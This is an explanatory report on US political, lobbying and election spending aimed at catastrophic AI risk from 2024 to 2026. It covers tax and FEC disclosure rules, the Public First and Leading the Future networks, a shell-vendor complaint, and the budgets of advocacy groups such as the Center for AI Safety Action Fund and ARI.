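# Political and Advocacy Spending on AI Safety in the United States, 2024–2026

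## What counts as political spending on AI safety?

Political spending on AI safety is the money that donors, advocacy groups and companies put into lobbying, advertising and elections to win laws against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, such as a system that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its developers' control. In the United States, this spending grew with fights over state and federal AI law that began in 2024. By the end of June 2026, the two largest AI political networks, which disagree about how to regulate AI, had put at least $44 million into House and Senate races, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). About $20 million of that came from the network that wants stronger safeguards.

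Most other AI safety money is recorded differently from political spending. When a philanthropic funder pays a university laboratory to study how language models fail, it often lists the grant in a public database with the recipient, amount, date and purpose. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, keeps such a database. *'I got crushed'* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a campaign advertisement from Oregon's May 2026 Democratic primary: "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs, Val Hoyle doesn't back down." A super PAC with AI industry funding paid for the advertisement. The quoted line doesn't mention AI, and no grant database lists the payment. Finding it requires searching Federal Election Commission (FEC) records and knowing that a committee with a name like Jobs and Democracy PAC is connected to AI.

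### What the law allows each kind of organisation to do

Most research institutes are 501(c)(3) charities, named after the section of the tax code that exempts them. Donors can deduct their gifts, and in exchange the charity must stay out of election campaigns entirely and keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of its activities. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Chung, 2025), explains that most charities have no fixed numerical limit on lobbying. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the courts look at how much time and money the lobbying takes and how central it is to the organisation. Courts have let charities keep their exemption with lobbying at between 5% and 20% of spending.

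A charity can avoid this vagueness by choosing the expenditure test of section 501(h), which sets a dollar limit on lobbying. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 the charity spends on its mission each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of everything above that, up to a maximum of $1 million. Under the scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity reaches that maximum at $17 million of spending. A charity that spends $5 million may spend $400,000 of it on lobbying, including at most $100,000 on grassroots lobbying, which means appeals to the public instead of to legislators. If it spent $600,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the excess, or $50,000, but it would keep its exemption unless its lobbying normally exceeded 150% of the limit over several years. Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities have chosen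 this test. Private foundations may not choose it, and generally owe a 20% tax on any lobbying they pay for.

The tax code's definition of lobbying is also narrower than what most people would call policy work. It covers pressing legislators about legislation and urging the public to do the same. It generally leaves out nonpartisan research, testimony a legislature officially requested, and conversations with agencies about anything other than legislation. A charity could publish a long, balanced analysis of an AI bill, testify on it by invitation, and correctly report no lobbying.

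Organisations that want to do more can set up a 501(c)(4) group. Gifts to it are generally not deductible, and it need not name its donors publicly. IRS guidance allows lobbying to be its sole activity. It may also work for or against candidates, as long as this is not its primary activity, according to the IRS's *Political activity and social welfare*. No fixed percentage determines when an activity becomes primary. Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* describes aggressive groups that treat 49% of spending as their working limit. That reading may be less secure since 2024, when a federal appeals court applied a test that, read strictly, rules out any substantial purpose outside social welfare. Chung found little case law on whether this changes much for political activity. The IRS cannot settle the question itself because Congress has for years barred it from spending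 money on new rules in this area.

If a 501(c)(4) group keeps its election spending to the customary 49% of its outlay and puts $10 million into elections, it has to spend at least $10.4 million on something else, such as lobbying, polling or issue advertising. A total that counts only election spending therefore leaves out more than half of the group's outlay.

Some organisations run both a charity and a 501(c)(4) group under similar names. The charity takes tax-deductible gifts, and the 501(c)(4) group lobbies. The Supreme Court pointed to this arrangement in 1983 when it upheld the limit on charities' lobbying.

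A super PAC is a federal political committee that only spends independently of candidates, so it may not give them money or coordinate with them. It must name its donors. It may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The contractor rule affects AI companies, many of which sell to the government. Transformer reported in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Perplexity, an AI search company with government contracts, gave $100,000 to a super PAC through a technically separate entity.

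Political spending on AI safety goes mostly to independent expenditures. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures as a political party committee* defines these as spending on messages that expressly advocate the election or defeat of an identifiable federal candidate and are not coordinated with a campaign. A message that uses words like "vote for" or "defeat" counts as express advocacy. Whatever the sponsor intended, a message without such words also counts if a reasonable person could read it, as a whole, only as a call to elect or defeat a candidate.

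Direct contributions go to a candidate's own campaign and are small. Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) puts the limit for an individual at $3,500 per election, or $7,000 per candidate across a primary and a general election. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $15 million to support one House candidate, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, according to a CNBC count cited in UA.News's *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Matching that would take more than 2,100 donors giving $7,000 each. Direct contributions still belong in the total, but an error in counting them would barely change it.

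Issue advertising is hard to classify. *The New Campaign Finance Sourcebook* describes it as political speech that may mention candidates or parties without expressly calling for anyone's election or defeat. Near an election, federal law treats some of it as "electioneering communications". The FEC's *Making electioneering communications* applies this term to broadcast, cable or satellite advertisements that name a candidate and reach the relevant voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Online advertisements are not included. Alliance for Justice's *Paying for issue advocacy advertisements* (2018) gives the example of a radio spot in Indiana asking listeners to tell Senator Donnelly to vote against a Supreme Court nominee. The spot was an electioneering communication because Donnelly was up for re-election, but it would have been an ordinary issue advertisement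 if it had run in July.

A July 2026 campaign shows how hard it can be to tell issue advertising from election spending. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million effort aimed at conservatives. Baeza Garcia (2026) covered it under the title *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. The same newspaper also ran the story as *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*, and reported that more than $7 million would go to advertising featuring four Republican members of Congress. A "project" to change conservative opinion is issue advertising, but a "campaign for Republicans" sounds like election work. The $15 million can't be classified without the scripts and air dates of the individual advertisements.

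### Which organisations count

Support for regulation can't be the test for AI safety spending, because groups on both sides of the fight favour some AI rules. Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, opposes Public First Action in several races, but it also says it wants a national framework of rules. CNBC found that both networks back some guardrails and overlap on protecting children online. They differ most over preemption, meaning a federal law or rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, but even Public First Action's co-founder Brad Carson accepts preemption if the federal law is comprehensive enough.

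The better test is the purpose an organisation states for itself. It yields three classes.

- Core groups have catastrophic AI risk as their stated purpose. All their lobbying, advocacy, advertising and election spending counts.
- Mixed groups combine catastrophic risk with other aims, such as child safety, jobs or opposition to technology companies. Only their spending on AI policy and AI-related elections counts, as far as anyone can separate it from the rest.
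- AI companies that support safety rules stand on a line of their own, because a company also lobbies for its commercial interests.

The total excludes research grants and the spending of Leading the Future and its allies, which matters only for comparison. It also excludes groups that work on AI without any stated concern for catastrophe. The Alliance for a Better Future, for example, is a coalition of family-policy organisations that planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026, according to Gorge News Center's *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (2026). Like the safety groups, it wants to preserve state AI laws, but its launch was about harm to children, so on that evidence it is excluded. It would move into the mixed class if it adopted catastrophic risk as a cause.

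Spending by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund clearly counts, because the fund is the advocacy arm of a charity that exists to reduce what it calls societal-scale risks from AI. Spending by better-known spenders is harder to classify.

Public First Action is the hardest group to classify, and its classification matters most because of its size. Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, launched it in 2025. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) lists three super PACs tied to it: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Together the four make up the Public First network. One reason to call it core is that a National Review report, excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *New bipartisan super PAC network aims to put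 the brakes on AI*, described its launch as a move "to advance AI safety". Another is that Transformer traced the super PACs' named individual donors to the AI safety and effective altruism communities, where people usually give because they worry about catastrophe.

But the test is a group's stated purpose, and the Public First network's is broader. Its mission, as quoted by Transformer, is to educate Americans about AI and advance "an AI Policy agenda supporting safeguards". In Axios, Stewart spoke first of protecting children and defending workers. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* quotes the network's concern with "kids, workers, consumers, and the American economy". The network therefore goes in the mixed class. Many people could reasonably disagree, since a group can have one motive and advertise on whatever themes poll well. Every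 total should show the network by name so that readers who consider it core can move it.

Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched in June 2026 with money from technology workers, unions and parents (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). It also belongs in the mixed class. A website in the group's name lists AI safety researchers in its coalition alongside union members, parents and progressives who have long fought corporate power (Guardrails Alliance, *Who we are*). Whether to include the group at all is disputed. In *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) places it with the "AI Populists", a separate faction from "AI Safety", and objects that the common label "pro-safety" hides the difference. Gage is right about the label, but a group that recruits safety researchers and asks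 for guardrails on AI fits the mixed class as defined. Leaving it out would mean judging how sincerely its members hold each concern.

Encode is a youth-led organisation that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 to campaign against biased algorithms. It has since worked on deepfakes and on chatbots and children, and it co-sponsored two California bills on catastrophic risk, SB 1047 and SB 53. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill. This range of work makes Encode mixed, although someone who looked only at its work on the two bills could call it core.

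Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the same two bills, is also a mixed case, but for a different reason. It is an economic-justice group, with guaranteed income among its main causes, and it backed the bills partly because both proposed a public computing cluster. Few would call it an AI safety organisation. Most of its budget has nothing to do with AI, so counting the whole budget would greatly overstate its spending on AI safety.

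The separate line is for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which supports state safety laws and gave $20 million to Public First Action. Critics object to separating it from the rest of its industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) combines Anthropic's money with that of OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz's founders, for a total of more than $180 million of industry influence. Scripps News, in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, calls Public First Action itself "A.I.-aligned". With a separate line, readers who hold either view can add Anthropic's money to the industry total or leave it out.

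These choices change the figures a great deal. A Newsweek analysis, which Financial Express relayed in *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*, counted spending by "AI-sceptic" groups and found only two candidates who had received more than $1 million in support. Bores was not one of them, although he had received $15 million. Newsweek must have left out either Jobs and Democracy PAC or the candidates who had already lost their primaries. Either choice could be defensible, but a reader who saw only the result would badly underestimate the size of the effort.

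### Pledged, raised, transferred and spent

News reports describe political money as pledged, raised, transferred or spent, often using all four terms in the same paragraph. Pledged money has been promised, while raised money has been received, or the group says it has. Transferred money has moved between two organisations that are both included in the total. In this report, money is spent when it leaves that set of organisations as a final payment, for example to a television station, a lobbyist or an employee.

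There are separate figures for the money the Public First network has pledged, raised, transferred and spent. It pledged $50 million for candidates who support regulation, according to Blaze Media. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Transformer had earlier found at least $5.5 million in transfers from the group to its super PACs. CNBC, using FEC data, put spending on candidates at $20 million by the end of June. The sum of these figures, $155.5 million, is not a measure of the network's spending, because the same money can be counted when it is pledged, raised, transferred and spent.

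CNBC's $20 million spending figure covers only money that went into congressional races, so the other $60 million the group raised was not all unspent. The figure excludes anything the group had paid by then for staff, polling or issue advertising. It also could not include the $20 million that Anthropic gave solely for educating the public about AI policy. The spending figure comes from official filings, while the $80 million raised is the group's own statement.

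Whether a payment is a transfer can depend on which committees the total includes. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reported in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* that Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting congressional candidate Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047. If the total includes that committee, the $3 million is a transfer and only the committee's own purchases count; otherwise, the $3 million counts as final spending.

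Spending totals also depend on the period they cover. A federal election cycle lasts two years, and the limits on contributions to candidates for the latest one applied from 6 November 2024 to 3 November 2026. Other contribution limits followed the calendar years 2025 and 2026, as Political Law Briefing (2025) noted. For a network that began in late 2025, the totals for the cycle and for calendar year 2026 are nearly the same. For an advocacy group with a steady budget, the cycle total is about twice the annual one. A total for 2024 to 2026 includes spending on the fight over SB 1047, but a total for "the 2026 cycle" does not, because the fight ended before the cycle began.

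### The fights that drew the money

- February to September 2024: SB 1047, in California. Wiener's bill would have made developers of the largest AI models test for catastrophic harms and take precautions against them. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.
- May to July 2025: the moratorium proposal. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the federal budget bill. The Senate struck it out on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.
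- September 2025: SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September.
- June 2025 to early 2026: the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart, which Bores sponsored in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties. CNBC reports that Leading the Future supports the final law, yet spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.
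- November 2025 to 2026: further preemption efforts. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed, and in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework that asks Congress to override them, as Common Dreams reported in *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's* Dark Money.
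- March to November 2026: the midterm elections. Primaries began in March, Bores lost his in June, and the general election followed on 3 November.

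## Why do grant databases and tax filings miss this money?

No law requires anyone to report spending on AI safety as a category. A researcher has to add it up from tax, lobbying and election records, which follow separate rules, and from whatever funders choose to publish. Grant databases and charity tax returns are the usual sources for totaling AI safety funding, but they cover gifts to 501(c)(4) groups poorly, and political money often goes to those groups first.

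### Grant databases

Publishing a grants database is voluntary, so the only thresholds and deadlines are the funder's own. Almost every major older foundation has one, but many of the largest individual donors do not, according to Kavate (2024), in *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?*

Coefficient Giving is more open than most funders. Its *Our Process for Publishing Grants* commits it to publishing entries for the "vast majority" of grants, usually within a few months. The policy allows rare exceptions where publicity would endanger a grantee or make its work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal environments. The staff may have had repressive governments in mind, but the wording could also cover a group lobbying for a contested AI bill.

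Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* says that the grants it recommends are awarded by a public charity, donor-advised funds, the Good Ventures Foundation, and a 501(c)(4) called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. Its database has included at least some 501(c)(4) grants. A 2018 entry, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Center for Popular Democracy Action Fund*, records a grant for a campaign on monetary policy. According to the entry, a 501(c)(4) organisation made the grant, and the recipient expected to spend it mainly on lobbying. The publishing policy therefore doesn't exclude such grants, but it doesn't guarantee a complete list of them.

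Many grant database entries don't name the legal entity that paid. Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, listed general support grants of $3 million each over two years to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy organisation, and the Center for Responsible Innovation, which does policy research and education. Because the terms match, these may be two grants or two versions of one entry, and a compiler would have to check before adding them. Neither entry shows how much the recipient spent on lobbying.

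Tax returns offer a partial check. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a summary of the Action Fund's returns, lists 29 grants worth $16.8 million in 2024. That total isn't limited to AI. A profile from another aggregator, Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, describes recipients ranging from housing campaigns to AI safety community-building. As of June 2026, the latest year in Grantable's summary was 2024, before the Public First network existed.

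### Tax returns

A 501(c)(4) group files a full Form 990 if it takes in at least $200,000 a year or holds at least $500,000 in assets. Smaller groups file shorter forms. The return is due four and a half months after the tax year ends, and any group gets a six-month extension if it requests one. A return for calendar year 2026 is due in mid-May 2027, or on 15 November 2027 with the extension, which is more than a year after the midterms. With the extension, a group whose tax year began in July 2026 can file as late as May 2028.

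Schedule B of the return covers donors who gave $5,000 or more. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) group has had to list only the amounts they gave. The group keeps their names in its own files, and the IRS does not routinely receive them. Charities must still give the IRS their donors' names, but most can remove them from the public copy.

Schedule I is more useful because it records the gift on the funder's return. A tax-exempt organisation that makes grants uses it to list each organisation it paid more than $5,000. One such schedule, hosted by ProPublica, lists $75,000 for the National Vote at Home Coalition, with the coalition's tax number, its 501(c)(4) status and the purpose, "General operating support". A researcher can therefore sometimes identify a 501(c)(4) group's funder from the funder's return. This doesn't work when the donor is a person or a company, since neither publishes a tax return.

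Schedule C covers politics and lobbying, but some groups that lobby don't have to report a lobbying total on it. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), only charities, whose lobbying is legally limited, complete Part II, which holds these totals. Part III applies to 501(c)(4) groups, unions and trade associations, but only if they collect membership dues or similar payments. A 501(c)(4) group that has no members and is funded by large gifts therefore reports no lobbying total, even if it does nothing but lobby.

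Dues don't fully solve this. The expense line in Part III combines lobbying with election work and attempts to sway the public on legislation, and some groups that collect dues don't have to complete it. Elsewhere on Form 990, groups report fees paid to outside lobbyists, but the salaries of staff lobbyists go into the general payroll figure, so a group with five lobbyists on staff and no outside firm would show zero on the lobbying line. The IRS's draft *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2026) still limits Part II-A to charities that chose the expenditure test.

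Schedule C covers elections much better. A 501(c)(4) group must state its total spending on political campaigns and name each political organisation it paid, with the amount. The main drawback is the delay, though the figures also don't always match other filings. The watchdog group CREW (2026) complained to the FEC about Americans 4 Security, a nonprofit that gave more than $3 million to super PACs in 2024. CREW could not calculate the exact political share of the nonprofit's spending because the super PACs and the nonprofit reported different figures for those gifts.

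### Lobbying reports

Federal lobbying reports appear much sooner, 20 days after each quarter ends. A lobbying firm must register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. These thresholds have applied since January 2025. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one contact with a covered official and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. If an advocacy group's director meets a senator twice and spends the rest of the quarter fundraising, the group may have nothing to report.

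Each lobbying report lists issues and bills but gives only one spending total for all of them, rounded to the nearest $10,000. If a mixed group lobbied on chatbots, export controls and preemption, the public record doesn't show how much it spent on preemption.

The total also depends on an accounting choice. An organisation that lobbies with its own staff can report its spending under the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions, which cover federal lobbying but not state lobbying or appeals to the public. Many can instead use a tax-code definition that includes all three. Suppose a group spends $60,000 in one quarter on lobbying Congress, $80,000 on lobbying in Sacramento and $100,000 on advertisements urging people to call their senators. It would report $60,000 under the first method and $240,000 under the second. The report has a box showing which method the group used, so a compiler can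 avoid treating the two figures as comparable. The larger figure is also incomplete, because the tax-code definition counts contact with executive-branch officials only if they are among the most senior or on the president's own staff.

States keep their own lobbying registers. In California, employers of lobbyists report to the Secretary of State every quarter, by the end of the following month. An organisation without a lobbyist must also report if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state decisions, including by urging other people to contact officials. The reports name the lobbying firms and list the bills, but again give no amount per bill. Newsom decided on SB 1047 and SB 53 at the end of September, and each year the report covering July to September was not due until 31 October.

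New York's register covers lobbyists and clients who expect to spend more than $5,000 in a year. Lobbyists report every two months, 15 days after the period ends, and clients report twice a year. An unusual state rule can also reveal the donors of a 501(c)(4) group. A client that spends more than $15,000 on lobbying in the state, and at least 3% of its total spending, must name sources that gave it more than $2,500. Charities are exempt, and other groups can apply for an exemption if disclosure would put their donors at risk. The 3% condition favours large national organisations. One that spends $20 million a year could spend $500,000 on lobbying in New York without having to name its donors, because 3% of its total spending is $600,000.

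### Election reports

Super PACs file two kinds of report with the FEC, one much sooner than the other. A super PAC that spends $10,000 or more on independent expenditures in a race must file a notice within 48 hours of the message reaching the public. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. The notice lists the payee, the amount, the candidate, and whether the spending was for or against the candidate.

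Super PACs disclose the money they receive only in periodic reports, which name donors who gave more than $200 in the calendar year. They file monthly or quarterly in election years, and quarterly filers switch to two reports a year in other years. The last report before the 2026 general election was due on 22 October and covered money received up to 14 October, and the next was due on 3 December. Transformer's *AI Policy FEC Tracker* collects new filings every six hours, but it can't show donations that committees have not yet had to report.

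Some groups time their spending around donor-report deadlines. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, describes Kentucky 4th PAC, a new super PAC that spent $6.5 million supporting Representative Thomas Massie in the final weeks of his primary. Its first donor report wasn't due until after he had lost. Petry also notes that FEC rules largely don't cover payments to social media influencers.

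A 501(c)(4) group can buy election advertisements directly rather than through a super PAC. According to Campaign Legal Center's (2021) suit against the FEC, the group must then report independent expenditures above $250 and name contributors who gave for political purposes. Donors who gave for the group's general work can stay anonymous. The group must also report electioneering communications within 24 hours once it has spent more than $10,000 on them in a year, but general donors can similarly stay anonymous.

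FEC reports cover only federal races and omit ordinary issue advertising. Some of the missing spending can be found in the online public files of television and radio stations, which must post the sponsor, schedule and price of advertisements about candidates or national political issues, normally within about a day. Online platforms have no equivalent federal duty.

| Record | Who files | What becomes public | When | What it leaves out |
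|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant database | Funders that choose to publish | Recipient, amount, purpose | Usually within a few months at Coefficient Giving | Most individual donors; withheld grants; how the recipient spent the money |
| Form 990, Schedule B | Tax-exempt organisations | For a 501(c)(4) group, gifts of $5,000 or more | 4½ months after the tax year, or 10½ with an extension | Donors' names |
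| Form 990, Schedule C | Tax-exempt organisations active in politics or lobbying | Charities' lobbying totals; 501(c)(4) groups' election spending and the political organisations they paid | Same as Schedule B | A 501(c)(4) group's full lobbying total |
| Form 990, Schedule I | Tax-exempt organisations that make grants | Organisations paid more than $5,000 | Same as Schedule B | Gifts from individuals and companies |
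| Federal lobbying report | Firms above $3,500 per client per quarter; organisations with their own lobbyists above $16,000 | Rounded total, issues, bills | 20 days after the quarter | Amount per bill; under one accounting method, state and grassroots work |
| California lobbying register | Employers of lobbyists, lobbying firms, and others spending $5,000 a quarter | Payments, firms, bills | One month after the quarter | Amount per bill; donors |
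| New York lobbying register | Lobbyists and clients above $5,000 a year | Payments, bills, some funders above $2,500 | Every two months for lobbyists, twice a year for clients | Funders of clients below the $15,000 or 3% test |
| FEC spending notice | Super PACs and other spenders, from $10,000, or $1,000 in the last 20 days | Payee, amount, candidate | 48 hours, or 24 in the last 20 days | For a super PAC, where the money came from |
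| FEC periodic report | Super PACs and other committees | Donors and payees above $200 a year | Monthly or quarterly in election years | Donors behind a 501(c)(4) group; many subcontractors |
| Station's political file | Television and radio stations | Sponsor, schedule, price | About a day | Online advertising; the sponsor's donors |

### Following one gift of $1 million

Suppose a software engineer gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) group on 1 September 2026, for its general work. On 16 October the group gives $1 million to a super PAC. The super PAC pays a television station, which broadcasts an advertisement on 22 October asking people to vote for a House candidate. The rules above determine when each step would become public.

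- By 23 October, the super PAC's 24-hour notice shows that it paid the station $1 million to support the candidate. The station's own file shows the same purchase.
- By 3 December, a month after the election, the super PAC's periodic report names the 501(c)(4) group as the source of $1 million.
- Between May and November 2027, the group's Form 990 shows a gift of $1 million with no name beside it. Schedule C of the same return names the super PAC and the amount.
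- No public record ever names the engineer.

If the group had paid the super PAC a week earlier, on 9 October, the report due on 22 October would have named the group before the election, but the engineer would still have been anonymous. If the engineer had told the group to pass the money to the super PAC, the super PAC would have had to report the engineer as the donor, because the law forbids giving in someone else's name. A gift for general work comes with no such instruction, and outsiders can rarely prove that a donor gave one.

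If the money had come from a tax-exempt fund instead, the fund's Schedule I would list the gift in 2027, and a grant database might list it sooner. Adding these records together would count the same $1 million several times.

The middle step of this example has a real counterpart. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found nearly $10 million from Public First Action in one super PAC's filing for a single period. That filing lists Public First Action as the donor, but not that group's own donors.

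### When the payee is a new company

The invented super PAC paid a station directly, but real ones usually pay an advertising agency or consultant to buy the airtime. Sometimes the payee is a company that seems to be little known.

On 5 May 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, the watchdog group complained to the FEC about two super PACs in the Leading the Future network. Think Big supports Democrats and American Mission supports Republicans. In the complaint itself, Campaign Legal Center (2026) calculated that Think Big had paid $6,499,447, or 96.8% of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had paid $4,123,003, or 94.4%, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. (The complaint's introduction gives a slightly higher figure for Summit Ridge, but only the lower one fits the percentage.)

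Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Their reported addresses are mail centres in Nevada, and Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no clients outside the Leading the Future network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for an unusually wide range of work, which in Lantern's case included polling, research, television advertising, direct mail and text messages. Campaign Legal Center infers that other firms did the work, and that the two companies exist to keep those firms' names out of the reports.

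A committee must name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. But in a 1983 opinion about Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC decided that a committee need not list the subcontractors of a genuine media vendor. It reasoned that the vendor was separate from the committee, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Later cases limited this exception. In one, the Senate candidate Woody Jenkins admitted paying a phone-bank company through his media vendor because he didn't want his campaign associated with the company, which had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. The FEC treated that as a violation.

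Under the 1983 opinion, the evidence looks bad for the two super PACs, but it is circumstantial. Campaign Legal Center acknowledges that public records don't show whether either company has employees, and a company with staff who plan and buy advertising would be more than a channel for payments. Three FEC commissioners also took a narrower view in a 2022 case, wanting subcontractors reported only where the first recipient merely passes the money on. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they complied with the law.

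The practice also occurs outside AI. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes similar complaints against the committees of a Texas congressional candidate and Lead Left PAC, which spent in Democratic primaries.

For anyone measuring political spending, an unknown payee is a smaller problem than an unknown donor. The amount, date and candidate are still public, and a payment to an outside company still counts as a final outlay, but the public record doesn't show what the money bought. In a notice filed on 10 June 2026, American Mission (2026) reported two payments to Summit Ridge, totalling $220,616.55, for messages about Kevin Hern of Oklahoma. It described one as "media placement / text messages" and the other as "media placement / media production". Neither description shows how much went to airtime or texting, or how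 much Summit Ridge kept.

The arrangement continued after the complaint. On 25 July, American Mission reported spending another $48,951.63 with Summit Ridge on text messaging, and $7,500 on media production.

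## Which advocacy groups work on catastrophic AI risk, and how large are their budgets?

At least nine organisations lobby or campaign on catastrophic AI risk in the United States year-round. All except Encode and the Future of Life Institute appear to have been founded in 2023 or later. Only three have a usable Form 990 for 2024, and none has one for 2025.

### The two largest documented budgets

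The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies in Washington and in state capitals, and it co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024. It is a 501(c)(4) group, formed in 2023 alongside the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco. It spent $139,139 in its first year. In 2024, it had revenue of $3,577,153 and expenses of $2,394,762, according to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit tax returns.

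The Action Fund had four employees that year, up from two at the end of 2023 according to Intellispect, a similar site. It spent $570,202 on their pay and benefits and $164 on advertising. Most of the rest went to outside firms: $501,237 for lobbying, $476,914 for legal work, and $765,098 in fees listed as "other".

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is slightly larger and works mainly on Congress and the executive branch. It is also a 501(c)(4) group formed in 2023, and it spent only $23,064 that year, according to its return on Siviq. In 2024 it had revenue of $5,244,469 and expenses of $2,592,128, according to Siviq. Just over half of those expenses, $1,353,285, went to its eight employees.

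The lobbying line on Form 990 leaves out the cost of a group's own staff. ARI reported $467,500 on that line, which it paid to two Washington firms, Navigators Global and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. But it spent $1,361,479 on the programme it calls "advocacy and lobbying". Some of that programme was probably relationship-building that the tax code wouldn't class as lobbying, so ARI's total lobbying spending was likely between the two figures.

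ARI's expenses are a better guide to its size than its revenue. Of the $5.2 million in revenue, $3.1 million was money that donors had promised but not yet paid. Nonprofits that use accrual accounting, as ARI does, generally record a firm promise as revenue in the year the donor makes it, even if the money arrives later. ARI ended 2024 with only about $265,000 in cash and savings.

Whether ARI is an AI safety group is debatable. The mission on its tax return is a governance framework that "protects the public from harm while continuing to foster innovation", with no mention of catastrophe. Its president, Brad Carson, later co-founded Public First Action, whose stated purpose is similarly broad. ARI therefore belongs in the mixed class, but its whole budget counts because all its programmes concern AI policy.

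### Groups with partial figures or none

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) group in Washington that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. According to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, four volunteers launched it in June 2023, it made its first professional hires that winter, and it reached its full staff of ten in January 2025. Its model bill, first published in April 2024, would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if the audit was inadequate.

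The only budget figures for the centre come from Impala, a database for grantmakers and grantseekers, which lists revenue of $673,200 and an operating budget of $301,500 for the "2024 filing year". These are probably 2023 figures, because Impala uses the same label for ARI's 2023 figures. The centre describes itself in its mission statement as a "nonpartisan research organization", but it is one of the most openly political groups in the field, so sorting organisations by mission statement would misclassify it.

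The Secure AI Project drafts and promotes bills that would make large AI developers publish safety plans and would protect whistleblowers. Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy for seven years, leads it. Siviq's *Secure AI Project* lists it as a 501(c)(4) group with revenue of $195,025 and no expenses in 2024. The group's tax return also includes a schedule meant for charities, which may be a mistake. The return lists Beckstead as working 40 hours a week without pay. The project may have only just started, or another organisation may have covered its costs.

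Whatever the explanation, the zero does not show how large the project later became. By early 2026, the Secure AI Project and Encode had both registered lobbyists in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). The two also run a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which someone compiling budgets from state records could easily mistake for a third organisation with its own budget.

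This report has no figure for Encode's own budget in any year. Encode's legal form isn't clear either. The Washington Examiner reports that Encode gave $10,000 in January 2026 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah. A 501(c)(3) charity may not donate to a campaign, so at least one part of Encode must have another legal form, most likely a 501(c)(4).

The other four groups also lack usable figures:

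- The Future of Life Institute, a charity founded in 2014, is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It lobbies in Washington and has paid for advertising, but it also makes research grants and works in Europe. Even a complete tax return would overstate its US policy work.
- ControlAI began in Britain in 2023 and campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It has since extended its lobbying to Washington. A British parent organisation doesn't normally file a Form 990, so a US return would cover only an American affiliate.
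- PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023. It organises protests and volunteer lobbying for an international pause, and its American branch, PauseAI US, is a separate organisation.
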